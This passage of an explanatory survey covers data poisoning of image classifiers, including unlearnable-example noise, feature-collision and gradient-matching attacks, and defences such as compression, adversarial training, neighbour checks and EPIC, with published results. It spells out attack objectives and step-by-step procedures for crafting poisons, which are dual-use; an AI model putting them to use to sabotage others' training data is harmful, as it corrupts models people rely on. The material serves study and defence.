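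Because every blend is close to the average 7, the poisoned images lie unusually close to one another. One of Gulciftci and Gursoy's defences computes each example's average distance to its nearest neighbours, by default the nearest 10% of the dataset, and flags the example if that distance is too *small*. This reverses the nearest-neighbour filter that Koh and colleagues defeated, which discards examples whose neighbours are too far away. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, this defence found all the poison and flagged no clean examples. A second defence, which uses a distance threshold, did equally well.

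Another of their methods compares the most common label among the nearest 10% of examples with the most common label among the nearest 20%. A poisoned "1" has other poisoned "1"s right next to it and real 7s a little further out, so the two labels differ. This method discarded more good data.

These scores apply to an attack whose patterns the defenders had studied. An attacker who knew about the rule could spread the poison out, although that would make it easier for the older filters to catch. Genuine data can also be crowded. An inbox may hold hundreds of near-identical newsletters, so a threshold that perfectly separates poisoned digits from genuine ones may not work for email.

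### Deep networks are harder to damage

Most of the attacks above target linear models, where the attacker can work out fairly precisely how a poisoned example changes the weights. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested whether the same approach works on deeper models. They also built a stronger attack, which leaves the labels unchanged and trains a second network to produce all the poisoned images at once, accounting for how the victim's weights will respond.

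The table shows the results with 3% poison, which adds 1,260 images to MNIST and 1,050 to CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 is a widely used 18-layer network.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Points lost to flipped labels | Points lost to the new attack | Hours to compute the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 15 |
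| MNIST, small convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 | 42, on eight processors |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 162, on eight processors |

Flipped labels barely affected the neural networks. When Lu and colleagues added one wrongly labelled image for every correctly labelled one, the accuracy of the two MNIST networks fell by only 0.10 and 0.07 points. Attacks designed for linear models did little better. Steinhardt and colleagues' attack, adapted to the convolutional network on MNIST, slightly raised its accuracy. Muñoz-González and colleagues' method, which runs the training steps backwards, took 2,153 hours, about three months, and lowered the same network's accuracy by 0.09 points.

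The new attack did more damage, though still a modest amount for the effort. Adding more poison lowered accuracy further, but at high rates the loss of accuracy was much smaller than the share of poisoned data. On Enron, by contrast, poisoning 3% of the data added 21 percentage points of error.

An attacker doesn't need to know exactly which model the victim will train. On MNIST, poison computed against the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points and that of the three-layer network by 1.47. But poison computed against logistic regression lowered the accuracy of the two networks by less than 0.3 points each.

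Lu and colleagues then tried several defences on MNIST. Discarding the 3% of examples with the highest loss barely reduced the drop in accuracy, from 1.50 to 1.49 points on the three-layer network. The best defence was Sever, which discards the examples whose gradients stand out most from the rest. It reduced the drop by only 12% to 24%, though the paper calls the reduction significant. On the convolutional network, for example, the drop went from 1.11 to 0.98 points. Later sections cover differential privacy and voting over data partitions, which limit the influence of poison without having to find it.

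### Large models and small ones

These results suggest that indiscriminate poisoning is a minor threat to large models trained from scratch, partly because it takes so much poison. Poisoning 3% of a dataset the size of LAION-400M would take 12 million images, 300 times the 40,000 that an attacker could have controlled by buying expired domains. Lu and colleagues also found that two older attacks on MNIST-1-7 grew weaker as the training set grew, even though the share of poison stayed at 3%. Effective poison also takes a lot of computation to produce, and they considered their own attack still too computationally demanding for larger datasets such as ImageNet. If an attack does work, the builder will probably see the drop in accuracy on trusted test data and can keep using the previous model.

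The evidence for large models is indirect. In 2022, Lu and colleagues knew of no earlier indiscriminate attack on a dataset more complex than MNIST or CIFAR-10.

Even when a model is large and pretrained, the part trained on new data can be small and exposed to poisoning. In the Dogfish experiment, Steinhardt and colleagues used a large pretrained network to turn 1,800 pictures into features, and trained only an SVM on top. Many builders fine-tune this way, and the attacker's target is then a linear classifier with a small training set. The attack still needed a lot of poison, since 5% poison had little effect and 30% raised the error to 22%.

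The threat is more serious for small models that retrain often on data from outsiders, such as the spam filter that Nelson and colleagues attacked. Frequent retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to add poison and leaves the defender less time to check each version before people rely on it. Jagielski and colleagues point to similar risks in security tools that learn from public submissions and in medical models that might one day learn from patients' devices. In their case study, poisoning a regression model changed the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 75% of patients, by an average of 93%.

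## What can be done when every training example has been slightly altered?

The defences against indiscriminate poisoning all need clean data, either as a majority of the training set or as a trusted sample. An availability attacker leaves little or none, so the defender has to keep the altered pictures and either process them to weaken the noise or train the model so that it doesn't rely on the noise.

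### How error-minimising noise works

The best-known way to make unlearnable examples is error-minimising noise, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, set out the calculation behind it:

- Choose *δ* and *f* together to make the average of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) as small as possible.

Here *x* is a training picture, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is the noise added to it, and *f* is a stand-in for the model that somebody may later train. A limit on *δ*, usually 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, keeps the noise too faint to notice. The attacker finds an approximate solution in four steps:

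1. Start with a stand-in network that has random weights.
2. Train it for a few steps on the pictures with their current noise.
3. Adjust the noise to reduce the network's loss further.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss falls below a chosen threshold.

An attacker can keep a model from learning useful features by adding noise that helps it fit its training data. Training changes the weights only while there is loss left to reduce. Once the model can predict the labels from the noise, the examples barely change its weights, and training does not move it towards the features of real dogs or parrots.

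### Why models rely on the noise

Attackers can also do the reverse and add noise that raises the loss of a fully trained network. Models trained on those pictures also do badly. To find out what the methods have in common, Yu and colleagues separated five kinds of noise from the pictures and gave each piece of noise the label of its picture. They then trained a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted colour values. It fitted 100% of the labels for four kinds of noise and 91.5% for the fifth, but only 49.9% for the original pictures. The noise is therefore almost *linearly separable*, which makes the labels much easier to learn from the noise than from the pictures.

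A rough calculation shows how such faint noise can outweigh a picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each). Suppose each class has its own random pattern of +8s and −8s, which is added to all its pictures. A linear classifier could score a picture by adding the values where the pattern is positive and subtracting those where it is negative. The noise then adds 3,072 × 8, or about 24,600, to the score for the right class. The picture's own values mostly cancel out. If they typically differ from the average by 60, they add or subtract about 60 × √3,072, or 3,300. The noise therefore affects the score about seven times as much as the picture does.

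In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues tested noise of this kind using one random pattern per class. The noise took about six seconds to make and cut the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.62% to 10.12%. The 2019 method by Feng, Cai and Zhou, which tackles the two-level problem directly, took more than five days and reduced accuracy to 15.76%. Yu and colleagues also made effective noise without training any network, by generating a cluster of random points for each class and arranging them as images. This took seconds for ImageNet, compared with dozens of hours for earlier methods.

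A model trained on altered pictures scores almost perfectly on new pictures with the same kind of noise. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, confirmed that the noise is responsible. When they took test pictures containing error-minimising noise and processed them to suppress it, accuracy fell from 99.85% to 11.89%.

### Why removing examples fails

A distance filter discards examples that lie far from the centre of their class. If the attacker adds the same pattern *δ* to every picture in a class, the centre *μ* also moves by *δ*. The distance from an altered picture to the new centre is ‖(*x* + *δ*) − (*μ* + *δ*)‖ = ‖*x* − *μ*‖, so the filter makes the same decisions as it would on clean data. Trimmed-loss fitting discards the examples that a model fits worst, but error-minimising noise makes every example easy to fit. Asking experts to check the labels doesn't help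 either, because the labels are correct.

Even a small share of clean data makes a large difference. Liu and colleagues varied the share of CIFAR-10 training pictures that carried error-minimising noise:

| Share of pictures altered | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.68% |
| 80% | 86.63% |
| 90% | 79.57% |
| 100% | 21.05% |

A defender who can obtain a few thousand clean pictures should therefore add them before trying anything more elaborate. The clean pictures need to cover every class. When Liu and colleagues altered all the pictures of cars and left the other nine classes clean, the model recognised only 0.1% of cars. This matters for face recognition, where each person is a class and can alter their own photographs.

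*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes noise that still does harm when half the data is clean. The noise is designed to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. This error is high when examples of different classes look alike. The method uses a network to turn the pictures into features, estimates how thoroughly the classes are mixed among similar pictures, and adjusts the pictures to mix the classes further.

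| CIFAR-10 training data | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| All clean | 95.12% |
| Clean half only | 91.16% |
| Clean half plus half with error-minimising noise | 92.51% |
| Clean half plus half with Bayes-error noise | 69.68% |
| All with Bayes-error noise | 28.12% |

A defender loses nothing by keeping the half with error-minimising noise, but would gain more than 20 points by finding and discarding the half with Bayes-error noise. Removal fails only when too little clean data remains.

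The "provably" in the paper's title refers only to a proof that the estimated Bayes error of the altered data will not fall. In the experiment the estimate rose from 5.65% to 24.53%, which would still allow a classifier to get about 75% of altered pictures right. This increase does not explain why accuracy on clean pictures fell to 28%.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the defender repeatedly searches for the small change to each picture, of size at most *r*, that most increases the model's loss, and trains the model on the changed picture. The model then can't keep its loss low by relying on a pattern that a change of this size can erase.

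Tao and colleagues proved that this also limits the loss on clean data. Let *x* be a clean picture, *x̂* the attacker's altered version and *y* the label. For any model *f*:

average of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) ≤ average of the largest *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) over all *x′* within *r* of *x̂*

The defender wants to reduce the left side but has no clean pictures to measure it. The right side depends only on the altered pictures, and adversarial training reduces it directly. The inequality holds because the clean picture is one of the candidates for *x′*. Suppose the attacker changed a colour value from 100 to 106. A defender with a limit of 8 considers every value from 98 to 114, including the original 100. A defender with a limit of 4 considers only 102 to 110, which leaves out the original.

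The bound assumes that the labels are correct and that the attacker's changes are no larger than *r*, measured in the same way. It applies to averages over all possible data, so a model trained on a finite sample still has to generalise. The bound is useful only if training makes its right side small, which is harder than fitting ordinary data.

In Tao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, six attacks reduced the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-18 to between 9% and 61%. Adversarial training, which searches for the worst change to each training example, raised it to between 83% and 87%. Adding random noise during training instead helped very little against most of the attacks.

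Adversarial training lowers accuracy when there is no attack. On clean data, it reduced accuracy from 94.62% to 85.18%. It also takes a lot of computation, and Tao and colleagues note evidence that it can make backdoors stronger.

Several attackers have tried to get around adversarial training. *Robust error-minimising noise* uses an adversarially trained network as the stand-in, so that the noise still works when the defender trains adversarially. It helped little in Liu and colleagues' tests, where adversarial training still reached 82.99% accuracy, compared with 84.80% against ordinary error-minimising noise. They describe the robust version as designed for adversarial training with a relatively small limit, which may be why it did little against a defender with a larger one.

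Attacks work much better when their changes exceed the size limit that adversarial training assumes. One method changes a single pixel in each picture by a large amount, exceeding a limit of 8 per colour value. Adversarial training then reached only 14.41% accuracy, worse than the 36.55% with no defence. A simple median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, restored accuracy to 85.16%.

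Adversarial training reached 74.5% accuracy on data altered with Bayes-error noise. Zhang and colleagues compare this with about 95% for normal training on clean data, but adversarial training lowers accuracy even without an attack. Tao and colleagues report 85% for adversarial training on clean pictures, and against that baseline the noise itself lowered accuracy by roughly 11 points.

### Compression

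In Image Shortcut Squeezing, a defence by Liu and colleagues, the defender compresses every training picture and then trains the model as usual. Training on CIFAR-10 took about a seventh as long as adversarial training.

The best type of compression depends on how the attacker made the noise. Networks tend to learn broad patterns early in training and fine detail later. Noise optimised against a barely trained network therefore consists mostly of broad patches, with large differences between the red, green and blue values. Converting the pictures to greyscale suppresses those differences. Noise optimised against a fully trained network has a fine texture, and JPEG compression at a quality setting of 10 out of 100 removes it along with other fine detail.

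The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of the twelve kinds of noise that Liu and colleagues tested. Targeted adversarial noise uses a fully trained network and pushes each picture towards a wrong class.

| Noise in the training pictures | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.68% | 92.41% | 85.38% | 83.79% |
| Error-minimising | 21.05% | 93.01% | 81.50% | 83.06% |
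| Robust error-minimising | 25.44% | 92.84% | 82.28% | 83.00% |
| Targeted adversarial | 8.17% | 9.11% | 83.87% | 81.94% |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 19.07% | 82.47% | 83.01% | 79.05% |
| One changed pixel | 36.55% | 42.44% | 82.53% | 79.10% |

Liu and colleagues report that their defence restored accuracy to 81.73% on average. That figure matches the average JPEG result across eleven of the twelve attacks. Without a defence, accuracy under those eleven attacks averaged about 26%. The twelfth attack, TensorClog, does little damage at this noise level, and accuracy is 88.70% even with no defence.

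Greyscale is the better choice when it works, since it lowers accuracy on clean data by only about two points. But it does almost nothing against targeted adversarial noise. A defender who doesn't know the type of noise can train one model on greyscale pictures and another on JPEG pictures, then compare the two models on a small set of trusted pictures. Without trusted pictures, JPEG is the safer choice.

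Compression works less well on larger pictures and against stronger noise. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a model trained on clean pictures reached 62.04% accuracy. Robust error-minimising noise cut this to 11.12%, and the better of the two compressions restored it only to 44.70%. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker doubled the limit on error-minimising noise to 16, neither compression brought accuracy above 64%.

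Liu and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, in which the attacker accounts for compression when calculating the noise. Error-minimising noise designed to survive greyscale held accuracy to 16.60% under that defence, but JPEG still restored it to 76.71%. Noise designed to survive both was weaker overall. Accuracy was 48.93% with no defence and 66.26% with both compressions. The researchers still expect better adaptive attacks to get past their defence eventually.

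### Purification with generative models

Compression throws away real detail along with the noise. A defender can instead use a generative model to try to rebuild the clean picture. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared several such purifiers with adversarial training. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where a model trained on clean pictures reached 94.01%.

| Defence | Unaltered pictures needed | Error-minimising noise | Targeted adversarial noise |
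|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 23.79% | 9.51% |
| Adversarial training | None | 83.86% | 81.82% |
| D-VAE | None | 88.75% | 83.22% |
| AVATAR | 50,000 | 88.46% | 90.76% |
| LE-JCDP | 10,000 | 90.69% | 91.60% |
| BridgePure | 500, each with an altered copy | 93.64% | 86.81% |
| BridgePure | 4,000, each with an altered copy | 93.87% | 92.91% |

D-VAE, the rate-constrained autoencoder mentioned earlier, separates the noise from the picture using only the altered data, so it suits a defender who has no other data. AVATAR and LE-JCDP use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. AVATAR's model was trained on the whole unaltered dataset, and a defender who had that dataset would hardly need to clean the altered copy.

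BridgePure needs far fewer clean pictures, but it also needs access to the attacker's tool. It works as follows:

1. The defender finds a few unaltered pictures from the same source as the altered dataset.
2. They run these pictures through the tool to get an altered copy of each.
3. They train a diffusion model on the pairs to turn an altered picture back into its original.
4. They apply this model to the whole altered dataset and train a classifier on the result.

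The defender needs access to the tool but does not need to know how it works. Access is realistic when the tool is a public service that does not make users prove they own the pictures. The unaltered pictures might come from old posts, a friend's photographs of a party, or visitors' photographs of paintings in a gallery.

BridgePure also worked on face recognition. On photographs of 100 people, error-minimising noise cut accuracy from 87.84% to 1.72%, and BridgePure restored it to 87.80% with 500 pairs. These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues tried several settings for each attack and reported the best result. A real defender would need some clean test pictures to find the best setting.

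In the simplest case, every picture in a class carries the same noise, and a defender with one leaked original can remove the noise without a generative model. The defender subtracts the original from its altered copy to find the noise, then subtracts that noise from the rest of the class. Yu and colleagues give this as a reason for attackers to use different noise on every picture.

### Starting from a pretrained model

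Many builders may weaken the attack unintentionally by starting from a pretrained model. In the CIFAR-10 experiment from *When Priors Backfire* described earlier, Li and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. It reached 61.82% accuracy when the training pictures contained error-minimising noise, compared with 84.10% when they were clean. The same kind of network trained from random weights on the noisy pictures reached only 16.42%.

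A pretrained network already has features that respond to the contents of natural images, so it can connect the labels to those features as well as to the noise. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and found that accuracy fell steadily.

Pretraining is an unreliable defence on its own. Against five other kinds of noise, the pretrained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 23.17% to 82.72%. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it reached 37.55% with error-minimising noise, compared with 90.96% on clean data. ImageNet consists mostly of images of objects and animals, so the features learned from it may be less useful for digits.

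Freezing a pretrained model's early layers during fine-tuning offers more protection than freezing its later ones. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) divided a pretrained ResNet-18 into four blocks and froze two at a time. With error-minimising noise, accuracy was 64.93% with the first two blocks frozen and 43.15% with the last two frozen. Early layers trained on natural images respond mainly to broad structure and pass on little of the finer noise. If training can change those layers, they learn to amplify that noise. Freezing the first two blocks reduced accuracy on clean data by about three points, to 90.54%.

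An attacker could respond by designing the noise against a pretrained network. Wang, Ni and colleagues found that this worked best when the defender used the same pretrained weights. Accuracy was 28% with those weights and at least 45% with others.

Li and colleagues' own two-level attack, called BAIT, is stronger. Let *x*ᵢ be a picture from class *i*, and *δ*ᵢ the noise for that class:

- The stand-in network learns to give *x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ its correct label, *i*.
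- The attacker adjusts the noise so that the network gives *x*ᵢ + *δ*ⱼ the wrong label, *j*.

To make BAIT's noise, an attacker might add the noise for "parrot" to a picture of a dog and adjust that noise until the network classifies the picture as a parrot. Ordinary error-minimising noise pushes the network towards the picture's correct label, whereas BAIT's noise has to produce a wrong label despite what the picture shows. The attacker first targets the wrong class that the network rates most likely, then random classes, and finally the class it rates least likely. The pretrained network's accuracy was 23.68% when only the first stage was used and 14.40% with all three.

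BAIT also worked on networks pretrained on other datasets, but strong compression undid most of its effect. JPEG compression at quality 20 raised accuracy to only 27.48%, while quality 10 raised it to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for clean pictures compressed the same way. Li and colleagues point out that quality 10 leaves obvious flaws in the pictures, but these matter little to somebody who only wants to train a classifier. Image Shortcut Squeezing already uses quality 10.

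### Who is defending against whom?

The "attacker" in these experiments is often the owner of the pictures, so some researchers swap the terms "attack" and "defence". For example, in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) call the noise a defence and learning from the altered pictures an attack.

Owners argue that others should not use their data without consent. Yu and colleagues give the example of a private company that collected more than three billion pictures of faces, without asking anyone, to build a commercial recognition system. Artists object to image generators that imitate their style. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, note that several lawsuits over the use of visual work for training are pending, and that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect machine-readable copyright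 reservations. But legal action usually comes after somebody has misused a picture, whereas an owner can add noise before publishing it.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* that an owner publish the altered dataset and send the noise privately to approved users, who can subtract it and train on the clean pictures. A hidden watermark helps the owner prove ownership if somebody leaks the cleaned pictures. To make removal easy, the method uses the same noise for every picture in a class, so a single leaked original can defeat it.

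Tao and colleagues consider the problem from the trainer's point of view. Companies gather training data from strangers and public websites, so a competitor could use the same noise for sabotage. They cite a survey of 28 organisations in which practitioners feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. A trainer entitled to use a dataset may also unknowingly receive altered pictures, and needs a way to recover them.

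Both concerns are legitimate. Adversarial training or JPEG compression works as well for a company ignoring an artist's wishes as for one cleaning up sabotaged data. Whether its use is a defence or a circumvention depends on the trainer's right to the data.

The evidence so far is discouraging for owners. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested BridgePure on Glaze and Mist, two public tools that alter paintings to stop image generators from copying an artist's style. With the artist's consent, they fine-tuned the generator Stable Diffusion on 20 protected paintings, and its output was full of irregular patterns or blocks. When they first cleaned the paintings with a BridgePure model trained on five or ten leaked pairs, those flaws disappeared. This was a visual comparison for a single artist, so it shows that the protection can fail but not how often.

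The noise may also protect against only one use. Ye and colleagues found that people could still use pictures altered by existing methods to train models for other tasks, such as dividing a scene into regions. According to *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, researchers have tested most protections for visual content only against opponents who adapt little or not at all. A trainer can keep downloaded copies until there is a better way to clean them, and the owner can't update the noise on those copies.

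## What protects one chosen input from being misclassified?

A targeted attacker who controls the labels can add the chosen input, the target, to the training data with the wrong label, and a large network will usually memorise it. The attack is harder when somebody else checks the labels. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants the system to pass one bag and can slightly alter a few training images, but a person checks every image and labels it correctly.

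### Feature collision

Feature collision works against a builder who takes a pretrained network and trains only a small classifier on its features. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a photograph of a dog, *t*, as a parrot. They take an ordinary picture of a parrot, *b*, and alter it to produce a poison, *p*. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write the attacker's problem as:

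- Choose *p* to make ‖*f*(*p*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + *β* × ‖*p* − *b*‖² as small as possible.

The feature extractor *f* is the part of the network that turns a picture into features. The first term is small if the poison has nearly the same features as the dog, and the second is small if the poison still looks like the original parrot. The number *β* sets the balance between them. A person labels the poison "parrot", so the classifier learns to assign that label to those features. The dog has almost the same features, so the classifier labels it "parrot" too.

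Shafahi and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on 1,800 images of dogs and fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target image and a single poisoned training image, and it always worked. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. This was an easy case for the attacker, because the classifier had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images and could fit any poison exactly.

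The attack usually fails if the builder retrains the feature extractor as well. The poison has the dog's features only because of flaws in the early layers of the original network. Retraining corrects those flaws, so the poison moves back among the other parrots in feature space, while the dog stays among the other dogs. Shafahi and colleagues found that a single poison no longer worked. They raised the success rate to about 60% by using 50 poisons and blending a faint copy of the target into each one, but their network still started from pretrained weights. Geiping and colleagues tried the feature-collision objective on a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 1.25% of the time.

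The attacker also has to know the feature extractor, or guess it well. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) deals with this by computing the poisons against several networks at once. Its method, the convex polytope attack, surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. A later version, Bullseye Polytope, puts the target near the centre of the poisons.

### Gradient matching

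Gradient matching also works on networks trained from scratch. If the attacker could add the dog photograph labelled "parrot", it would pull the model's weights in a certain direction during training. The attacker instead alters real parrot pictures so that, together, they pull in the same direction:

- Choose the alterations to make 1 − (*g*ₜ · *g*ₚ) / (‖*g*ₜ‖ × ‖*g*ₚ‖) as small as possible.

In this formula, *g*ₜ is the gradient of the loss on the dog labelled "parrot", and *g*ₚ is the sum of the gradients of the poisoned parrot pictures. The result is 0 if the two point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposed. In a model with only two weights, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. The formula leaves out the gradients' lengths because they vary greatly during training.

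Geiping and colleagues carry out the attack as follows:

1. Take a network already trained on clean data and keep its weights fixed.
2. Pick some training pictures from the class that the attacker wants the model to give as its answer.
3. Add random noise to them, within a set limit.
4. Randomly shift, crop or flip the pictures, then adjust the noise to improve the match. Do this 250 times.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from eight random starts and keep the best set.

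The random shifts and flips in step 4 matter because builders commonly alter training pictures in this way. When step 4 left them out, the builder's alterations cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. Including them raised it to 91.25%.

The attacker matches the gradients at only one set of weights, but the victim's weights change throughout training. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, each step also lowers the loss on the mislabelled target. When they trained a new ResNet-18 on the poisoned data, the alignment stayed positive throughout.

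On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and pixel changes of up to 16 on a 0 to 255 scale, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18. With a limit of 8, it succeeded 45% of the time in a standard benchmark. Those poisons worked only 8% of the time on VGG11, a different type of network, but poisons computed against several types worked 35% of the time. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, altering 0.05% of them gave an 80% success rate. Computing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

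### Why the usual checks miss both attacks

Clean accuracy is almost useless for detecting these attacks. In seven comparisons by Geiping and colleagues, gradient matching lowered it by an average of about 0.1 points, so rejecting examples that lower accuracy also fails. Searching for a trigger doesn't work either, because neither attack plants one.

Outlier filters do little better than chance. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and ran a filter that discarded 500 images, 248 of them poisoned. Random selection would have removed about 200 poisoned images. Discarding data at random doesn't reliably stop the attack either. When they discarded a random 70% of an ImageNet training set, the attack still worked in three of five runs.

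### Checking the labels of an example's neighbours

Feature collision does leave one clear trace. The poison carries the label "parrot", but its features lie among those of dogs. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, use this mismatch to find it:

1. Turn every training picture into features with a network trained on clean data.
2. For each picture, find the *k* pictures with the most similar features.
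3. Discard the picture if its own label is not the most common label among those *k*.

The defender should set *k* to more than twice the number of poisons. Suppose 50 poisons labelled "parrot" surround one picture of a dog. If *k* is 60, as many as 49 of a poison's neighbours could be other poisons, and the check would keep that poison. If *k* is 101, at least 52 of its neighbours are genuine pictures, mostly of dogs, and the check discards it. The defender doesn't need to know the exact number of poisons as long as *k* is large enough.

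Peri and colleagues tested the neighbour check on 16 feature-collision attacks with 50 poisons each. With *k* = 5,000, it removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and none of the attacks succeeded. The network's clean accuracy was 74.6%, about the same as without poison. A filter that discarded the images furthest from their class centre caught only 395 poisons. Against the convex polytope attack, which used five poisons among about 500 fine-tuning images, the neighbour check removed nearly all the poisons but also 4.3% of the clean images.

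The check is much weaker against gradient matching, whose poisons don't have to be near the target in feature space. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that the check reduced the attack's success rate only from 25% to 21%.

### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

To find which poisons make gradient matching work, Yang and colleagues removed different combinations of 500 poisons. They found that about 8% were enough for the attack to succeed. The attacker can alter each picture only slightly, which for most pictures is too little to match the target's gradient closely.

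During training, the gradients of the effective poisons move away from those of their class and towards the target's. Each poison starts from a different picture and its gradient follows a different path, so the poisons' gradients don't resemble one another either. These poisons don't necessarily have a high loss, so trimmed-loss fitting would miss many of them.

The researchers' defence, EPIC, removes these isolated examples during training:

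1. Train normally for a warm-up period.
2. In each class, pick a set number of central examples, chosen so that every example's gradient is close to that of a central one.
3. Assign every example to its nearest central example.
4. Discard any central example that has no others assigned to it.
5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few epochs (passes through the training data).

A class might have six examples whose gradients are single numbers: 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 5.0, 5.1 and 9.0. If the defender picks three central examples, the best choice is 1.1, either 5.0 or 5.1, and 9.0. No other example is assigned to 9.0, so EPIC discards it. Picking more central examples leaves more of them isolated, so EPIC removes more poison and more good data.

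The table shows results against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a noise limit of 8. The percentages after "EPIC" are the share of examples picked as central.

| Defence | Epochs | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25% | 92.48% | 15 min |
| Neighbour check | 40 | 21% | 91.86% | 2 h 25 min |
| EPIC, 10% | 40 | 2.7% | 90.92% | 22 min |
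| None | 200 | 45% | 94.95% | 1 h 18 min |
| EPIC, 10% | 200 | 2.3% | 92.50% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 20% | 200 | 1.0% | 89.71% | 1 h 35 min |
| EPIC, 30% | 200 | 0.7% | 87.05% | 1 h 28 min |

The 10% setting seems to offer the best trade-off, since it stops most attacks and lowers accuracy by about 2.5 points over 200 epochs. Poison-aware adversarial training gave similar protection in the 40-epoch tests but took about two hours. Longer training nearly doubled the attack's success rate against undefended models, so a defence tested only on short runs may look better than it is.

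EPIC did not reduce accuracy when the builder trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. It cut the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack from 86% to 1%, and clean accuracy stayed just under 95%.

The loss of accuracy in training from scratch probably comes from discarding clean data. *SAGE* reports that EPIC removed more than 19,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images when defending against gradient matching, while SAGE removed fewer than 900.

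It is also unclear how well EPIC would work against an attacker who plans for it. Such an attacker would need effective poisons with similar gradients, so that none is isolated. Yang and colleagues argue that this would take a lot of computation and might weaken the attack, but they did not test this. Koh and colleagues defeated several filters for linear models using the same idea of clustering the poison.

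### Some inputs are much easier to attack than others

Researchers usually report a targeted attack's average success over randomly chosen targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that success can vary widely around this average. They used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and ran eight trials of each of these 900 attacks. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

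A defender can estimate which inputs are most vulnerable to poisoning without running any attacks. A small amount of poison is more likely to cause an input to be misclassified if models keep changing their predictions for it. Xu and colleagues train *M* models on clean data from different random weights, and record each model's prediction for the input after each of *N* epochs. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of those *M* × *N* predictions that are correct. With 100 models and 40 epochs, an input with 3,600 correct predictions out of 4,000 has an EPA of 0.9. A version for inputs without known labels uses the share of predictions that agree with the most common one.

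The final model's confidence is a poor substitute for EPA. One group of plane pictures had an average confidence of 99.99% but an EPA of only 0.92, and attacks on them succeeded 91% of the time. Another group had slightly lower confidence but an EPA above 0.99, and attacks on them succeeded 47% of the time.

The table compares attack success rates for inputs with the highest and lowest EPA. In the two "last layer" rows, the builder trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. TinyImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes.

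| Attack and setting | Highest EPA | Lowest EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, planes, 1% poison | 47.3% | 93.8% |
| Gradient matching, dogs, 1% poison | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| Gradient matching, dogs, 0.1% poison | 26.3% | 66.2% |
| Feature collision, last layer, 1% poison | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye Polytope, last layer, 1% poison | 49.8% | 94.7% |
| Gradient matching, TinyImageNet, 0.05% poison | 65.6% | 25.0% |

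A clean model already misclassifies some inputs with a low EPA, which could exaggerate the gap. The last-layer tests avoid this problem because they used only pictures that every clean model had classified correctly by the end of training, and they still found a large gap. The measure failed on TinyImageNet, where the ranking was reversed. Xu and colleagues suspect that its 500 training images per class were too few for stable predictions.

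EPA also separates the extremes better than it ranks the inputs in between. Across 200 random plane pictures, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, though it was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope.

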